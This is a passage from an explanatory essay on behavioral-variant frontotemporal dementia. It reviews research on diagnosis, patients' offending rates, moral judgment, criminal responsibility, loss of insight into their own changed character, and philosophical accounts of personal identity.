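The name affects the diagnosis a patient receives. Of the 25 right-sided patients in the 2026 study, 16 met the criteria for bvFTD and 14 met the criteria for the semantic language variant, so at least five met both. One clinic could describe a patient as someone whose behavior has changed, while another could describe the same patient as someone who has lost the meanings of things.

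Supporters of a separate diagnosis say it would help doctors recognize patients whom they now miss or send to psychiatrists. They also argue that right-sided disease has more varied causes than left-sided disease, including several gene mutations and types of protein clump. Thompson and colleagues reply that the variety comes from grouping patients by their scans. They cite a study in which right temporal shrinkage went with two different syndromes. One resembled bvFTD and mostly involved tau, and the other was a loss of semantic memory and involved TDP-43. If these patients had been grouped by symptoms, the semantic group would have had a single protein. This is a good argument against a diagnosis based on scans alone, though it doesn't rule out one based on symptoms.

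An international working group of 105 specialists from 52 centers tried to settle the matter. In their 2025 consensus statement, Ulugut and colleagues report that the group agreed on three areas of difficulty:

- loss of non-verbal knowledge, including knowledge of people, places, tastes, emotions and social cues
- altered social and emotional behavior
- altered priorities, meaning absorption in particular interests and changed tastes

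The working group required 70 percent agreement on each term. It replaced "lack of empathy" with "altered emotional expression" and "disinhibition" with "altered social reaction," because the older terms imply a cause that nobody has established. It could not agree on a name for the disease or on formal diagnostic criteria. In August 2026, Thompson's team called for one set of criteria for left-sided and right-sided disease that includes changes in behavior and trouble recognizing people as well as language problems. The working group plans to test its checklist in several countries first.

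### Whether character survives without the knowledge

A host who serves steak to a vegetarian is not inconsiderate if nobody told him about her diet. Similarly, a husband who carries on as usual while his wife cries has not necessarily stopped caring about her. He may still be disposed to comfort sad people but not understand that she is sad. Most of the patients tested could still understand sincere remarks, so she could tell him plainly that she is sad and would like him to sit with her. If he then did so gladly, it would be strange to say that his character had changed. If he understood her and still wanted only his sandwich, lost knowledge would not fully explain his behavior.

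Several findings suggest that for many patients it isn't. The case notes from the 2024 cohort describe a woman who left all her social clubs, including a book club where she was president, but still liked gardening by herself. She had kept her motivation but directed it away from people. She may have found company confusing, or people may have stopped mattering to her. Some researchers think the disease shifts pleasure itself from people to objects.

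The order of symptoms can also count against an explanation based on lost knowledge. The 64-year-old man whose disease began in the right temporal lobe lost empathy well before he had trouble remembering faces. His normal early tests might have missed a loss of social knowledge, but his coldness did not begin with a failure to recognize his family.

For some traits, there is no clear answer to whether character or knowledge has failed. Tact is partly knowing what embarrasses people, and loyalty to a friend requires knowing who the friend is. Someone who has permanently lost that knowledge can still mean well, but can no longer be tactful or loyal as they used to be. Character depends much more heavily on semantic memory than on episodic memory. Despite severe episodic memory loss, Henry Molaison could forget a conversation within minutes and remain courteous, because he still knew what courtesy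 was and could see when someone needed help.

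## Knowing that an act is wrong and doing it anyway

Many people with bvFTD break rules that they can still state. One 59-year-old woman visited the same private property every day because she enjoyed it. She kept going back after being warned that she would be prosecuted, and the police arrested her for trespassing. Given the warning, ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation for her conduct.

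### How often patients offend

Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco memory clinic, including hers, for words such as "shoplifting" and "police." They counted acts that broke the law or could have led to legal trouble. Since falling ill, 37 percent of the 171 people with bvFTD had done something of this kind, compared with 8 percent of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease. It was the first sign of illness in 14 percent of the bvFTD group and 2 percent of the Alzheimer's group. These were the main types of offense:

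| Offense | bvFTD | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| Traffic violations | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| Sexual advances | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Trespassing | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Violence or threats toward people | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Public urination | 4.1% | 0.2% |

About half of the violence in the bvFTD group was verbal. The traffic figure is less striking given the 13 percent rate the researchers cite for people aged 72 and over in the general community. The people with Alzheimer's disease often broke the law for a different reason. When a grocery store called the police about an 83-year-old woman who had taken a pie, she said she had forgotten about it.

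Other clinic studies have found higher rates. In *Guilty by suspicion?*, Janine Diehl-Schmid's group in Munich asked caregivers directly about crimes and reported that 54 percent of 32 people with bvFTD had committed at least one. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies and found average rates of 53 percent in bvFTD and 12 percent in Alzheimer's disease. Most of the offenses were minor.

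Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, read the records of 220 Swedish patients and found criminal behavior in 42 percent of those with frontotemporal degeneration and 15 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Autopsies had confirmed the diagnoses, so misdiagnosis can't explain the difference. Of the 50 offenders with frontotemporal degeneration, 41 had offended more than once. The researchers knew each patient's diagnosis as they read, however, which may have affected what they noticed.

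Police records give much lower figures. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline* (Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues, 2025) linked Finland's national health and police registers. In the four years before diagnosis, the police had recorded crimes by 13 percent of 1,059 people with frontotemporal dementia and 5 percent of 80,540 with Alzheimer's disease. The people with frontotemporal dementia were around nine years younger, which may account for part of the gap. Eighty-five percent of them had no recorded crime from four years before diagnosis to four years after.

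The clinic studies count acts too minor for court, while police records miss many thefts that families settle privately with the shop. The true rate of serious lawbreaking is probably closer to the Finnish figure. Only 4 percent of the Finnish patients with frontotemporal dementia committed a recorded crime after diagnosis. Ginters and colleagues suggest that advancing illness, care, and the loss of driver's licenses and guns help explain the fall in crime after diagnosis.

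### What patients say about right and wrong

Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, tested whether patients had forgotten what is wrong. They asked 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people to rate 24 acts, including cutting in line and selling someone a defective car, from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong). The groups' average totals were 62, 66 and 64, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the patients still knew right from wrong.

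A total score is a crude measure of this knowledge because it shows how harshly someone judges overall, but not whether they judge the right acts harshly. Random answers would average 60. The patients evidently did not answer at random, since their ratings were about as consistent as the other groups', but comparing ratings of individual acts would provide better evidence.

The same people then considered two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. Most people in every group said they would flip a switch so that the trolley killed one person instead of five. But 58 percent of those with frontotemporal dementia would also push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, compared with 23 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease and 19 percent of the healthy people. The patients with frontotemporal dementia expressed no discomfort about either choice, and those who would push the man explained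 that this would save more lives. Patients with vmPFC damage also tend to choose pushing him.

Mendez and colleagues suggest that the patients had lost an automatic feeling for the stranger. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure emotion, and 11 of the 26 patients refused to push him.

Later studies suggest that moral judgment is not entirely intact either. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients were unusually willing to approve of harm even in low-conflict dilemmas, which the six vmPFC patients in Iowa had answered normally. According to *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, people with bvFTD often treat accidental harm as intentional and attempted harm as permissible. Such a person might know that harm is bad and still blame a waiter who spills soup by accident more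 than one who tries to spill it on a customer and misses.

### Whether utilitarian choices show a lack of feeling

In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2023), Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues challenge the idea that patients favor the greater good because they feel too little. They interviewed seven people with mild bvFTD and seven healthy older people about seven dilemmas. Two involved harming one person to help several. In the other five, the good of strangers conflicted with the participant's own interests or family, as in deciding whether to give blood repeatedly to keep someone alive. Both groups were about equally willing to choose the greater good, although a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

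When describing their feelings, the patients mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while the healthy people mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. One patient called it "fantastic to save a life." When the interviewer asked about their most important value, three patients and one healthy person named some form of kindness. Five patients but only one healthy person said they would not break a rule.

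These interviews are good evidence that patients can make utilitarian choices without malice or indifference, but weaker evidence that the patients' feelings were normal. Pleasure is a natural response to the thought of giving blood, but one patient felt "empowered" to approve the removal of a man's kidney to help a family. Before the interviewer asked what that meant, the patient had asked, "You want one of those feelings words, right?" Some patients may have been naming the emotion they thought the interviewer wanted. Antoniou and colleagues themselves suggest that a reduced sense of guilt makes it easier to favor the greater good.

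Despite their respect for rules, six of the seven patients broke the rules of the interview by trying to change the terms of a dilemma. One proposed sharing a dose of medicine between two children, although half a dose would not work. The researchers did not observe how any of the patients behaved at home, so the interviews cannot show whether those who valued kindness acted kindly.

### Missing emotion, missing restraint or a misread situation

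Suppose a man with bvFTD pockets a bar of chocolate in a shop and later agrees that stealing is wrong. He may have felt none of the unease that stops most people from stealing. He may have felt uneasy but been unable to hold back. Or he may not have realized that he was stealing, because he thought the chocolate was a free sample. Brad Dickerson, a neurologist quoted in Alzforum's *When Frontotemporal Dementia Leads to Crime*, expects that patients offend for different reasons, including these three.

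The explanations predict different behavior:

| Explanation | If a guard is watching | If someone explains that the chocolate is for sale | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing emotion | He stops only if he minds being punished | He takes it anyway | He is untroubled |
| Missing restraint | He may take it anyway | He may take it anyway | He regrets it |
| Misread situation | He takes it openly | He puts it back | He is embarrassed once he understands |

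The woman who kept trespassing does not fit the third explanation well, because the warning should have corrected any misunderstanding. Her daily visits look more like a compulsion than a sudden impulse, but she may still have been unable to resist the urge. Another patient in the San Francisco study kept asking strangers for their telephone numbers and told the police that he felt no remorse, which suggests that he lacked the emotion. Several of the Swedish patients could say that their conduct was inappropriate, yet they carried on and made excuses, which may have been a sign of guilt or just an attempt to avoid trouble.

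Case notes rarely record enough to show why a person does something they know is wrong. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* links antisocial behavior in people with dementia to a weaker aversion to causing harm. This supports weaker aversion as an explanation, but the study did not measure executive function, so poor restraint might also have contributed.

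Missing emotion is therefore the best-supported explanation for patients with bvFTD as a group, though not by much. A better experiment would offer patients small real temptations, vary the supervision and explanation they receive, and record their bodily responses before they act.

### The argument about responsibility

Courts in many countries use some version of the M'Naghten rule, which dates from a case in 1843. It allows an insanity defense only if the defendant did not understand the nature of the act or did not know that it was wrong. The argument for holding a patient responsible under this rule is short:

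1. People are responsible for a wrongful act if they understood what they were doing and knew that it was wrong.
2. Many people with bvFTD understand and know this when they offend.
3. They are therefore responsible for those offenses.

The second premise is open to doubt, because a patient who calls theft wrong in a doctor's office may not have had that thought in the shop. It also depends on what counts as knowing. Some legal tests ask whether the defendant could "appreciate" that the act was wrong. Sfera, Osorio and colleagues (2014), in *Neurodegeneration Behind Bars*, say that patients often keep this appreciation but may be incapable of acting on it. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* raises the possibility that insensitivity to bad outcomes reduces appreciation itself. Most patients can probably appreciate a wrong if that only means recognizing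 it, but many cannot if it also means giving the wrong some weight.

The first premise leaves out self-control. Some legal tests also ask whether defendants could make their conduct conform to the law, which supports a different argument:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they were able to respond to the reasons against it.
2. bvFTD can destroy that ability in someone who can still state the reasons.
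3. If it did so in a particular case, and the person offended as a result, that person is not responsible.

Philosophers call the ability in the first premise reason-responsiveness. It is central to one form of compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. (People with bvFTD seem to share this view. Bourgeois-Gironde, Cova and colleagues (2012), in *Judgments about moral responsibility and determinism*, found that their judgments about responsibility were still compatibilist.)

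Darby, Edersheim and Price, in *What Patients With Behavioral-Variant Frontotemporal Dementia Can Teach Us About Moral Responsibility*, argue that reason-responsiveness depends on several mental capacities. BvFTD impairs some of these more than others, so a patient may respond to certain reasons in certain situations but not to others. The man in the shop might leave the chocolate alone when a guard is watching but be unmoved by the shopkeeper's loss. On Darby and colleagues' view, a court would have to ask which reasons he could respond to when he took the chocolate. If it treated reason-responsiveness as all or nothing, it could take his caution near the guard as proof that he was fully responsible.

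This fits the mixed evidence about patients better than a single test of knowledge does, but it is harder to apply, partly because an impulse that someone could not resist looks much like one they did not try to resist. Group studies help little in judging an individual defendant, and the harm-aversion task has no clear cutoff for impairment. *The Applicability of Psychological and Moral Distinctions in an Emerging Neuroscientific Framework*, Gligorov's editorial on the paper, notes the difficulty of combining neuroscience with commonsense psychology. A doctor can measure how quickly a patient switches between tasks, but not whether he could have resisted taking the chocolate.

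Excusing people because they don't care about a wrong might also seem to excuse every callous criminal. One reply is that a disease took away the patient's concern for others in middle age. But people with lifelong psychopathy did not choose their lack of concern either, so this difference does not by itself justify treating the two groups differently. Mario Mendez, who led the 2005 study, told Alzforum that people with frontotemporal dementia tend to act on impulse, whereas sociopaths plan their crimes and manipulate others. That difference supports an excuse based on poor control more than one based on not caring.

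The philosopher Dana Kay Nelkin considers the second kind of excuse in *Frontotemporal Dementia and the Reactive Attitudes* (2019), where she asks whether resentment is appropriate toward someone who has lost the capacity to care. It might not be, she suggests, if moral demands apply only to people who can care, or if only such people can deserve praise or blame. She finds both ideas promising but leaves open how caring relates to what a person deserves. But patients who speak warmly about kindness, as in the interviews by Antoniou and colleagues, may still care about some things, and so might be blameworthy for some acts but not others.

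A diagnosis alone should not excuse an offense, because most of the Finnish patients had no recorded crimes and many healthy people speed or steal. The defense has to connect the disease with the particular act. In *The Forensic Psychiatry of Frontotemporal Dementia*, Silva similarly argues that experts should set out the basic psychiatric and legal facts of a case before bringing in the neuroscience.

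The legal outcome often depends on whether anyone has recognized the disease. Bruce Miller told Alzforum about a man who faced charges of exposing himself to children after he repeatedly urinated in a public park. Prosecutors dropped the charges after they learned that the man also urinated compulsively in other places and Miller sent them a letter about the man's condition. Miller thinks that courts are generally lenient once they know about the disease, but that undiagnosed patients fare badly. According to Diehl-Schmid, patients in Germany can be prosecuted, but courts take the dementia into account when setting the penalty.

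Courts can be less lenient when someone has been seriously harmed. In 2010 a US court convicted Joel Dreyer, a psychiatrist, of illegally supplying large amounts of addictive painkillers. One person had died of an overdose. Experts thought that Dreyer had frontotemporal dementia, but the court sentenced him to ten years in a prison medical facility. A higher court later overturned the sentence because the judge should have held a hearing on whether Dreyer was competent, meaning able to take part in the proceedings. A patient can be incompetent at trial and still have been responsible for the crime.

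A court that excuses a patient may still have to protect other people. Adonis Sfera, a forensic psychiatrist, argues that state hospitals are unsuitable because they aim at rehabilitation, which is impossible in a progressive disease. But many dementia care homes refuse people with frontotemporal dementia because they are so mobile.

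## Loss of insight and outdated self-description

A man with bvFTD who insults his neighbors may still describe himself as polite, because he used to be. Anosognosia, or loss of insight, is a failure to recognize one's own illness, deficits or change of character. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that it affects up to 75 percent of people with frontotemporal dementia. The 1998 diagnostic criteria for bvFTD required it, but the 2011 criteria left it out.

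Researchers measure insight in three ways. They can have a clinician judge it from interviews with the patient and family, compare the patient's answers to a questionnaire with a relative's answers about the patient, or compare how well the patient thinks they did on a test with how well they actually did. To find out whether a mistaken self-description used to be correct, researchers also have to ask what the patient was like before the illness.

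### Three ratings of the same person

Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, asked that question. They studied 12 people with the frontal variant of frontotemporal dementia (an older name for bvFTD), 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people. All of them described their current personality on the Interpersonal Adjectives Scale. A close relative of each person filled in the same questionnaire twice, to describe the person now and before the illness. For healthy people, the earlier date was before retirement or five years earlier. The scale covers eight traits, and ten points on each is one standard deviation.

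To measure insight, the researchers added up the absolute differences between each person's self-rating and their relative's current rating on eight traits. The average total was 146.7 for frontotemporal dementia (about 18 points per trait), 95.3 for Alzheimer's disease (about 12) and 68.6 for healthy people (about 9). The frontotemporal group's total was significantly higher than those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

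These totals don't show whether patients were flattering themselves or describing an earlier self. For that we need the direction of each gap and the rating of the past. These are the averages for six traits in the frontotemporal group:

| Trait | Change since before the illness, according to relatives | Self-rating compared with relatives' rating now | Self-rating compared with relatives' rating of the past |
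|---|---|---|---|
| Aloof, introverted | +21.9 | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Unassured, submissive | +16.6 | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Gregarious, extraverted | −21.4 | +18.8 | −2.6 |
| Cold-hearted | +10.8 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Warm, agreeable | −7.4 | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| Assured, dominant | −16.0 | +8.9 | −7.1 |

If relatives gave the average patient an aloofness score of 50 for the years before the illness, they would now give 72, while the patient would claim 51. (The 50 is invented, but the gaps between the scores are real.) The patient's score almost exactly matches the relatives' description of the past, but if we had only the current ratings, the patient would seem to be playing down a fault by 21 points. A patient who only wanted to look good might just as well have claimed 40.

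The patients' ratings of their own assurance are even harder to explain as self-flattery. Rankin and colleagues count assurance as a good quality, yet these patients rated themselves as less assured than before the illness. If they had scored 50 then, relatives would now give them 34 and the patients would give themselves 43, so the patients seem to have noticed almost half of the decline.

The results for warmth are less clear. Patients rated themselves about five points warmer, and five points less cold-hearted, than relatives remembered them being before the illness. An outdated self-image could explain about two-thirds of the gap between patients' and relatives' ratings of the patients' current coldness. The rest might be due to vanity, or relatives might remember the patients as colder than they were.

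Rankin and colleagues report that patients' self-ratings were closer to their earlier personality than to their current one on six of the eight traits, and that the other two were ties. They count a trait as a tie when the two gaps are within two points of each other, and by that rule assurance should also be a tie, which leaves five. This is still good evidence that the patients understood the questionnaire, since careless answers would be unlikely to be so close to the past ratings.

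People with Alzheimer's disease also had an outdated view of themselves on some traits. They rated themselves 12.3 points less submissive than relatives now rated them, but within a point of how submissive they had been before. Their self-ratings of coldness and aloofness were about as accurate as those of healthy people.

The study's main weakness is its small size. Patients varied widely, so an average self-rating that matches their past personality could hide some who overrated themselves and others who underrated themselves. The ratings of past personality also came from relatives' memories. If relatives remembered the patients too fondly, a flattering self-description would look like an outdated one.

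A larger study, *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* (Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), found that people with bvFTD also overrate their own empathy. Relatives gave 28 people with bvFTD an average score of 21.0 for concern for others, compared with 28.8 for healthy people. The patients rated themselves 5.8 points higher than their relatives did, or 26.8, while healthy people gave themselves about 28. The gap between the patients' and relatives' ratings could reflect either self-flattery or an outdated self-image.

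### Why better memory does not update the self-image

Rankin and colleagues found that people with bvFTD had a more outdated self-image than people with Alzheimer's disease, even though people with bvFTD usually remember recent events better. This suggests that remembering recent behavior is not enough to keep a self-image current.

Learning from an event takes more than remembering it. Suppose a father who thinks of himself as patient shouts at his daughter, and she leaves in tears. To revise his opinion of himself, he has to recognize that shouting was unfair, feel that it matters, and connect the incident with his belief that he is patient. He could remember all of it and still fail at any of these steps.

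Massimo, Libon and colleagues (2013), in *Self-appraisal in behavioural variant frontotemporal degeneration*, provide good evidence that forgetting is not the main problem. They asked patients to rate their own performance immediately after tests of memory, naming and grammar. Among 49 people with bvFTD, these ratings were not significantly related to their scores on any test. Among 73 people with Alzheimer's disease, only the memory ratings were inaccurate. The patients with bvFTD had little time to forget how they had done, and the study compared their ratings with test scores rather than a relative's opinion.

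### Errors without embarrassment

One explanation is that patients notice their mistakes but no longer feel bad about them. Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2017), in *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?*, tested this in 17 people with bvFTD, 20 with Alzheimer's disease and 35 healthy people. Participants had to press button 1 when an X appeared on a screen. On a third of the trials, a beep followed, signalling them to press button 2 instead. Anyone who had already pressed button 1 was supposed to correct the error by pressing button 2 at once.

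The people with bvFTD corrected 94 percent of their errors, compared with 99 percent for healthy people and 75 percent for those with Alzheimer's disease. They also slowed down after an error. But their faces showed little of the embarrassment or amusement that the other groups showed, and they did not sweat more after errors than after correct responses. They showed about as much anger, disgust and other negative emotion as healthy people, and their skin still responded normally to a sudden loud noise.

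Participants predicted how many errors they would make on the task and afterwards estimated how many they had made. The bvFTD group made more errors than the other groups and more than they had predicted, yet their estimates afterwards were lower than their predictions. Estimates closely followed the real number of errors in healthy people but not in the bvFTD group.

Scherling and colleagues suggest that embarrassment marks a mistake as important enough to change one's opinion of oneself. Without it, patients can correct one error after another and never conclude that they are doing badly. This could also explain why some patients keep driving or working when they can no longer do so safely.

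This account is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The beep meant "press button 2" whether or not someone had made an error, so a patient could correct errors just by obeying it. The slowing is better evidence that patients registered their mistakes. The researchers also excluded anyone who corrected fewer than half of their errors, which would remove the patients least likely to notice their mistakes. Among people with bvFTD, how much embarrassment or amusement they showed did not significantly affect how well their estimates tracked their performance. The experiment shows that blunted embarrassment and poor self-assessment occur together, but not that one causes the other.

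### Failed self-monitoring

Another possibility is that patients do not check their behavior as it happens. The clearest evidence comes from people whose brain injuries do not worsen over time. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Social Behavior*, Beer, John and colleagues (2006) studied four men who had injured the underside of both frontal lobes 23 to 42 years earlier, four people whose strokes had damaged the upper, outer part of the frontal lobes, and eight healthy people.

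A stranger asked each participant nine questions, such as when they had last cried in front of someone, and told them they could decline to answer. Three judges, who did not know that anyone had brain damage, read the transcripts and rated how appropriate the answers were. The four men with orbitofrontal injuries revealed more than was appropriate. They knew as well as anyone else how much people usually tell a stranger, but they did not realize that they had said too much.

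The researchers then showed participants a video of their own conversation. The four men became more embarrassed than they had been just after talking, and the increase was larger than in the comparison groups. Their amusement, fear, anger and disgust showed no unusual change. They could evidently still feel embarrassed, so the problem was probably that they had not been monitoring themselves during the conversation.

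Four patients is a very small sample, and Beer and colleagues did not ask the men again how appropriate they had been. The men may have been embarrassed without quite knowing why, or may just have disliked seeing themselves on screen. The second explanation is less likely because the other participants also watched themselves.

Video seems to help people with frontotemporal dementia less. El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière (2022), in *Who am I?*, describe an experiment by Virginia Sturm and colleagues in which patients sang karaoke alone and then watched a recording of it. They showed less embarrassment and weaker physical reactions than healthy people. A recording can make up for poor self-monitoring but not for emotion that the disease has blunted. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because Beer and colleagues relied on what participants said they felt, while Sturm's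 team also took physical measurements.

Scherling and colleagues cite an earlier study by their group in which patients with bvFTD learned exactly how they had done on a task and still did not adjust their opinion of their ability. If poor monitoring were the whole problem, the feedback should have helped.

Poor monitoring may still contribute. In other studies, patients with frontotemporal dementia often didn't say so when they made a mistake, and those with worse attention missed more of their mistakes. *Investigating Neuroimaging Correlates of Early Frailty* links poor awareness of everyday limitations in bvFTD to tissue loss in the insula and cingulate cortex, which help people track the results of their actions.

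### Whether the self still seems worth attention

Patients might also lack the motivation to keep their self-image accurate. Shany-Ur, Lin and colleagues looked for brain changes that could explain this in *Self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease relies on neural structures mediating reward-driven attention* (2014). They studied 78 people with one of five neurodegenerative diseases and 46 healthy people. Each participant and someone who knew them well rated how easily the participant could do 30 things, such as washing dishes, remembering familiar names and accepting criticism.

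This table shows how much higher or lower the self-ratings were than the informants' ratings. The maximum score was 40 for each of the first two areas and 35 for each of the last two.

| Group | Daily tasks | Thinking and memory | Control of emotions | Dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bvFTD (21 people) | +6.7 | +7.7 | +2.6 | +7.6 |
| Right temporal variant (7) | +1.9 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +6.7 |
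| Alzheimer's disease (35) | +2.9 | +4.9 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Healthy people (46) | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

Only the people with bvFTD significantly overrated themselves in all four areas. Those with the right temporal variant did so only in dealing with people, where their informants also rated them especially low. Healthy people slightly underrated themselves in every area.

The researchers then compared the ratings with brain scans. They left out people who clearly underrated themselves, because modesty and overconfidence may have different causes, which left 77 of the 124 people. Those who overrated themselves more tended to have more shrinkage in the upper and lower frontal lobes (mostly on the right), the right insula, and deeper structures such as the putamen and caudate. These results held when the researchers adjusted for how much each person's abilities had declined.

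Some of these regions help direct attention toward long-term goals, and others help assign value to things. Shany-Ur and colleagues therefore suggest that an accurate self-image is partly a goal that a person has to care about. If thinking about oneself no longer feels worthwhile, nothing prompts the person to revise the old image. Other researchers use the term anosodiaphoria for a lack of concern about an illness or deficit that the patient may be fully aware of.

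The scans fit this idea but cannot confirm it, because the putamen and the frontal lobes do many things besides valuing the self, and the study did not measure how much patients cared about being accurate. A direct test would be to reward patients for correct self-ratings. If their ratings improved, they must have had the information all along.

### New events and old self-knowledge

The last explanation is that a patient might store new events but fail to use them to revise their general knowledge of their own character. Most people know whether they are generally shy without recalling particular occasions. This knowledge is a kind of semantic memory, and it depends partly on the temporal lobes.

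Sollberger and colleagues found some support for this view. Across 102 people, most of whom had a neurodegenerative disease, those who overrated their own empathy tended to have lost tissue in the lower outer part of the right anterior temporal lobe. But this region also helps people understand what others feel. A man who can't see that his remark has hurt someone has little evidence that he has become less kind. He might keep an outdated self-image because he misreads other people, even if he is still able to revise it.

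Results for the semantic language variant, which damages the temporal lobes, are inconsistent. In the study by Sollberger and colleagues, sixteen people with this variant overrated their empathy by 7.7 points, more than the bvFTD group did. But the eight in Shany-Ur and colleagues' study did not overrate themselves in any area, including dealing with people. People with this variant may judge their abilities more accurately than their empathy, or the samples may have been too small.

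The best-supported explanation for bvFTD is that patients' failures no longer matter enough to them to change how they see themselves. This fits their lack of embarrassment, the weak effect of feedback and the fact that they misjudge themselves in so many areas. In the right temporal variant, where patients mainly overrate how well they deal with people, lost social knowledge probably plays a larger part. Researchers have not yet followed the same patients for years to see which problem comes first.

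### What patients say when asked who they are

El Haj and colleagues gave 13 people with bvFTD and 15 healthy people one minute to complete the sentence "I am..." as many times as they could. The researchers sorted the answers into physical descriptions, such as "tall," social roles, such as "retired," and psychological traits, such as "kind." The patients averaged 5.8 answers and the healthy people 8.7. The largest difference was in psychological traits, where the patients averaged 1.8 answers and the healthy people 3.1.

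El Haj and colleagues interpret this as a weakened sense of self, but difficulty producing words could explain much of it. The patients produced 46 percent fewer words than the healthy people when asked for words beginning with P, but only 34 percent fewer statements about themselves. In both groups, people who produced more words also tended to produce more statements. Scores on a memory test were not significantly related to the number of statements, which is further evidence that poor memory is not the main obstacle.

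The researchers also counted the answers without checking whether they were true, so a patient could give many answers and still have an outdated self-image. A patient who calls himself kind, hardworking and sociable would score three points, even if his wife would say that none of these has been true for years.

### Ratings from overburdened relatives

Researchers who compare patients' ratings with relatives' ratings assume that the relative is right. *Functional Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* notes that researchers widely regard informants as the most valid source on a patient's personality, although their relationship with the patient can affect their ratings. Caring for someone with dementia is exhausting, which may lead relatives to rate the patient harshly.

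A caregiver who rates a patient too harshly can make the patient's insight look worse than it is. Suppose a man's true warmth score is 35 and he rates himself 45, an error of 10 points. If his exhausted wife rates him 28, the gap between their ratings is 17 points, and he seems to have much less insight than he does.

Relatives who feel more burdened tend to rate people with dementia as less agreeable, less conscientious and less open, and as more prone to worry and distress, even when researchers adjust for the severity of the dementia. This doesn't prove that the ratings are unfair, because a disagreeable or unreliable patient is harder to care for. Burden probably biases the ratings to some extent, and the patient's behavior probably also causes some of the burden.

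Caregiver burden seems to have little effect on ratings of extraversion, and the largest gaps in Rankin and colleagues' study were on two related traits, aloofness and gregariousness. Bias from tired relatives therefore more plausibly explains part of the gap on coldness than the gaps on those two traits.

Loss of insight also appears in studies that do not use relatives' ratings. Massimo and colleagues compared patients' self-assessments with their test scores, and Scherling and colleagues counted patients' errors directly. The claim that patients describe an earlier self is easier to challenge because it depends on relatives' memories. The strongest test would use personality questionnaires that patients had filled in years before they became ill.

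### Patients who keep some insight

If loss of insight affects at most 75 percent of people with frontotemporal dementia, at least a quarter keep a fair amount of it. Insight can also be partial. In Shany-Ur and colleagues' study, people with bvFTD gave themselves a total of 117 out of 150, higher than the 93 their informants gave them but well below the 137 healthy people gave themselves, so they evidently knew that some things had become difficult. Four of the 21 rated themselves low enough for the researchers to exclude them from the analysis of overrating.

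Insight may also be better preserved in some forms of the disease. Some people develop frontotemporal dementia together with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* compares how much change patients and informants reported. Among 15 people with bvFTD alone, the median apathy score was 1 by their own account and 38 by their informants'. The gap was smaller among eight people who also had ALS, with median scores of 9 and 26.5.

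In a review of 46 studies, Gallingani and colleagues found that people with dementia who are more aware of their deficits are often more depressed, while those who are less aware are often more apathetic. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Alzheimer's disease, and only two of the studies covered frontotemporal dementia. A person with bvFTD might know about the illness and not be troubled by it, so a doctor assessing insight should ask patients both what has changed and whether they mind.

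## Whether a person with changed character is still the same person

A woman whose husband has bvFTD may say that he is not the same person she married, and still sign forms as his wife. She need not be contradicting herself, because "the same person" has two meanings. Numerical identity means being the same individual, while qualitative identity means being alike. Identical twins are very alike, but they are two people. The husband may be the same individual with a very different character. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone numerically the same person over time, and so about whether a change of character could ever end one person's existence and begin another's.

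### Locke, Reid and Parfit

John Locke tied personal identity to consciousness in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. On his view, a person today is the same as an earlier person if today's consciousness "can be extended backwards" to the earlier one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity and Ethics*, readers typically take this to mean remembering the earlier person's thoughts and experiences.

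A hypothetical patient, Ruth, remembers her wedding, her children's births and the promises she has made, but no longer cares about her family. By the memory criterion, she is clearly the same person as before. The criterion gives a less plausible result for Henry Molaison, who could not remember the previous afternoon. It seems to imply that someone else lived through it.

One of Locke's remarks complicates Ruth's case. He wrote that if we took away all consciousness of our actions and sensations, "and the concernment that accompanies it," it would be hard to say what personal identity consists in. Ruth remembers her promises but feels no concern about them. But Locke was imagining a total loss, and Ruth still minds being hungry or in pain.

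In the 18th century, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected to the memory criterion with a story about a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. By that criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Reid concluded that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for personal identity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*. On his view, Ruth's good memory isn't what makes her the same person. He also thought that nothing more basic could explain identity, so her lost affection would not make her someone else either.

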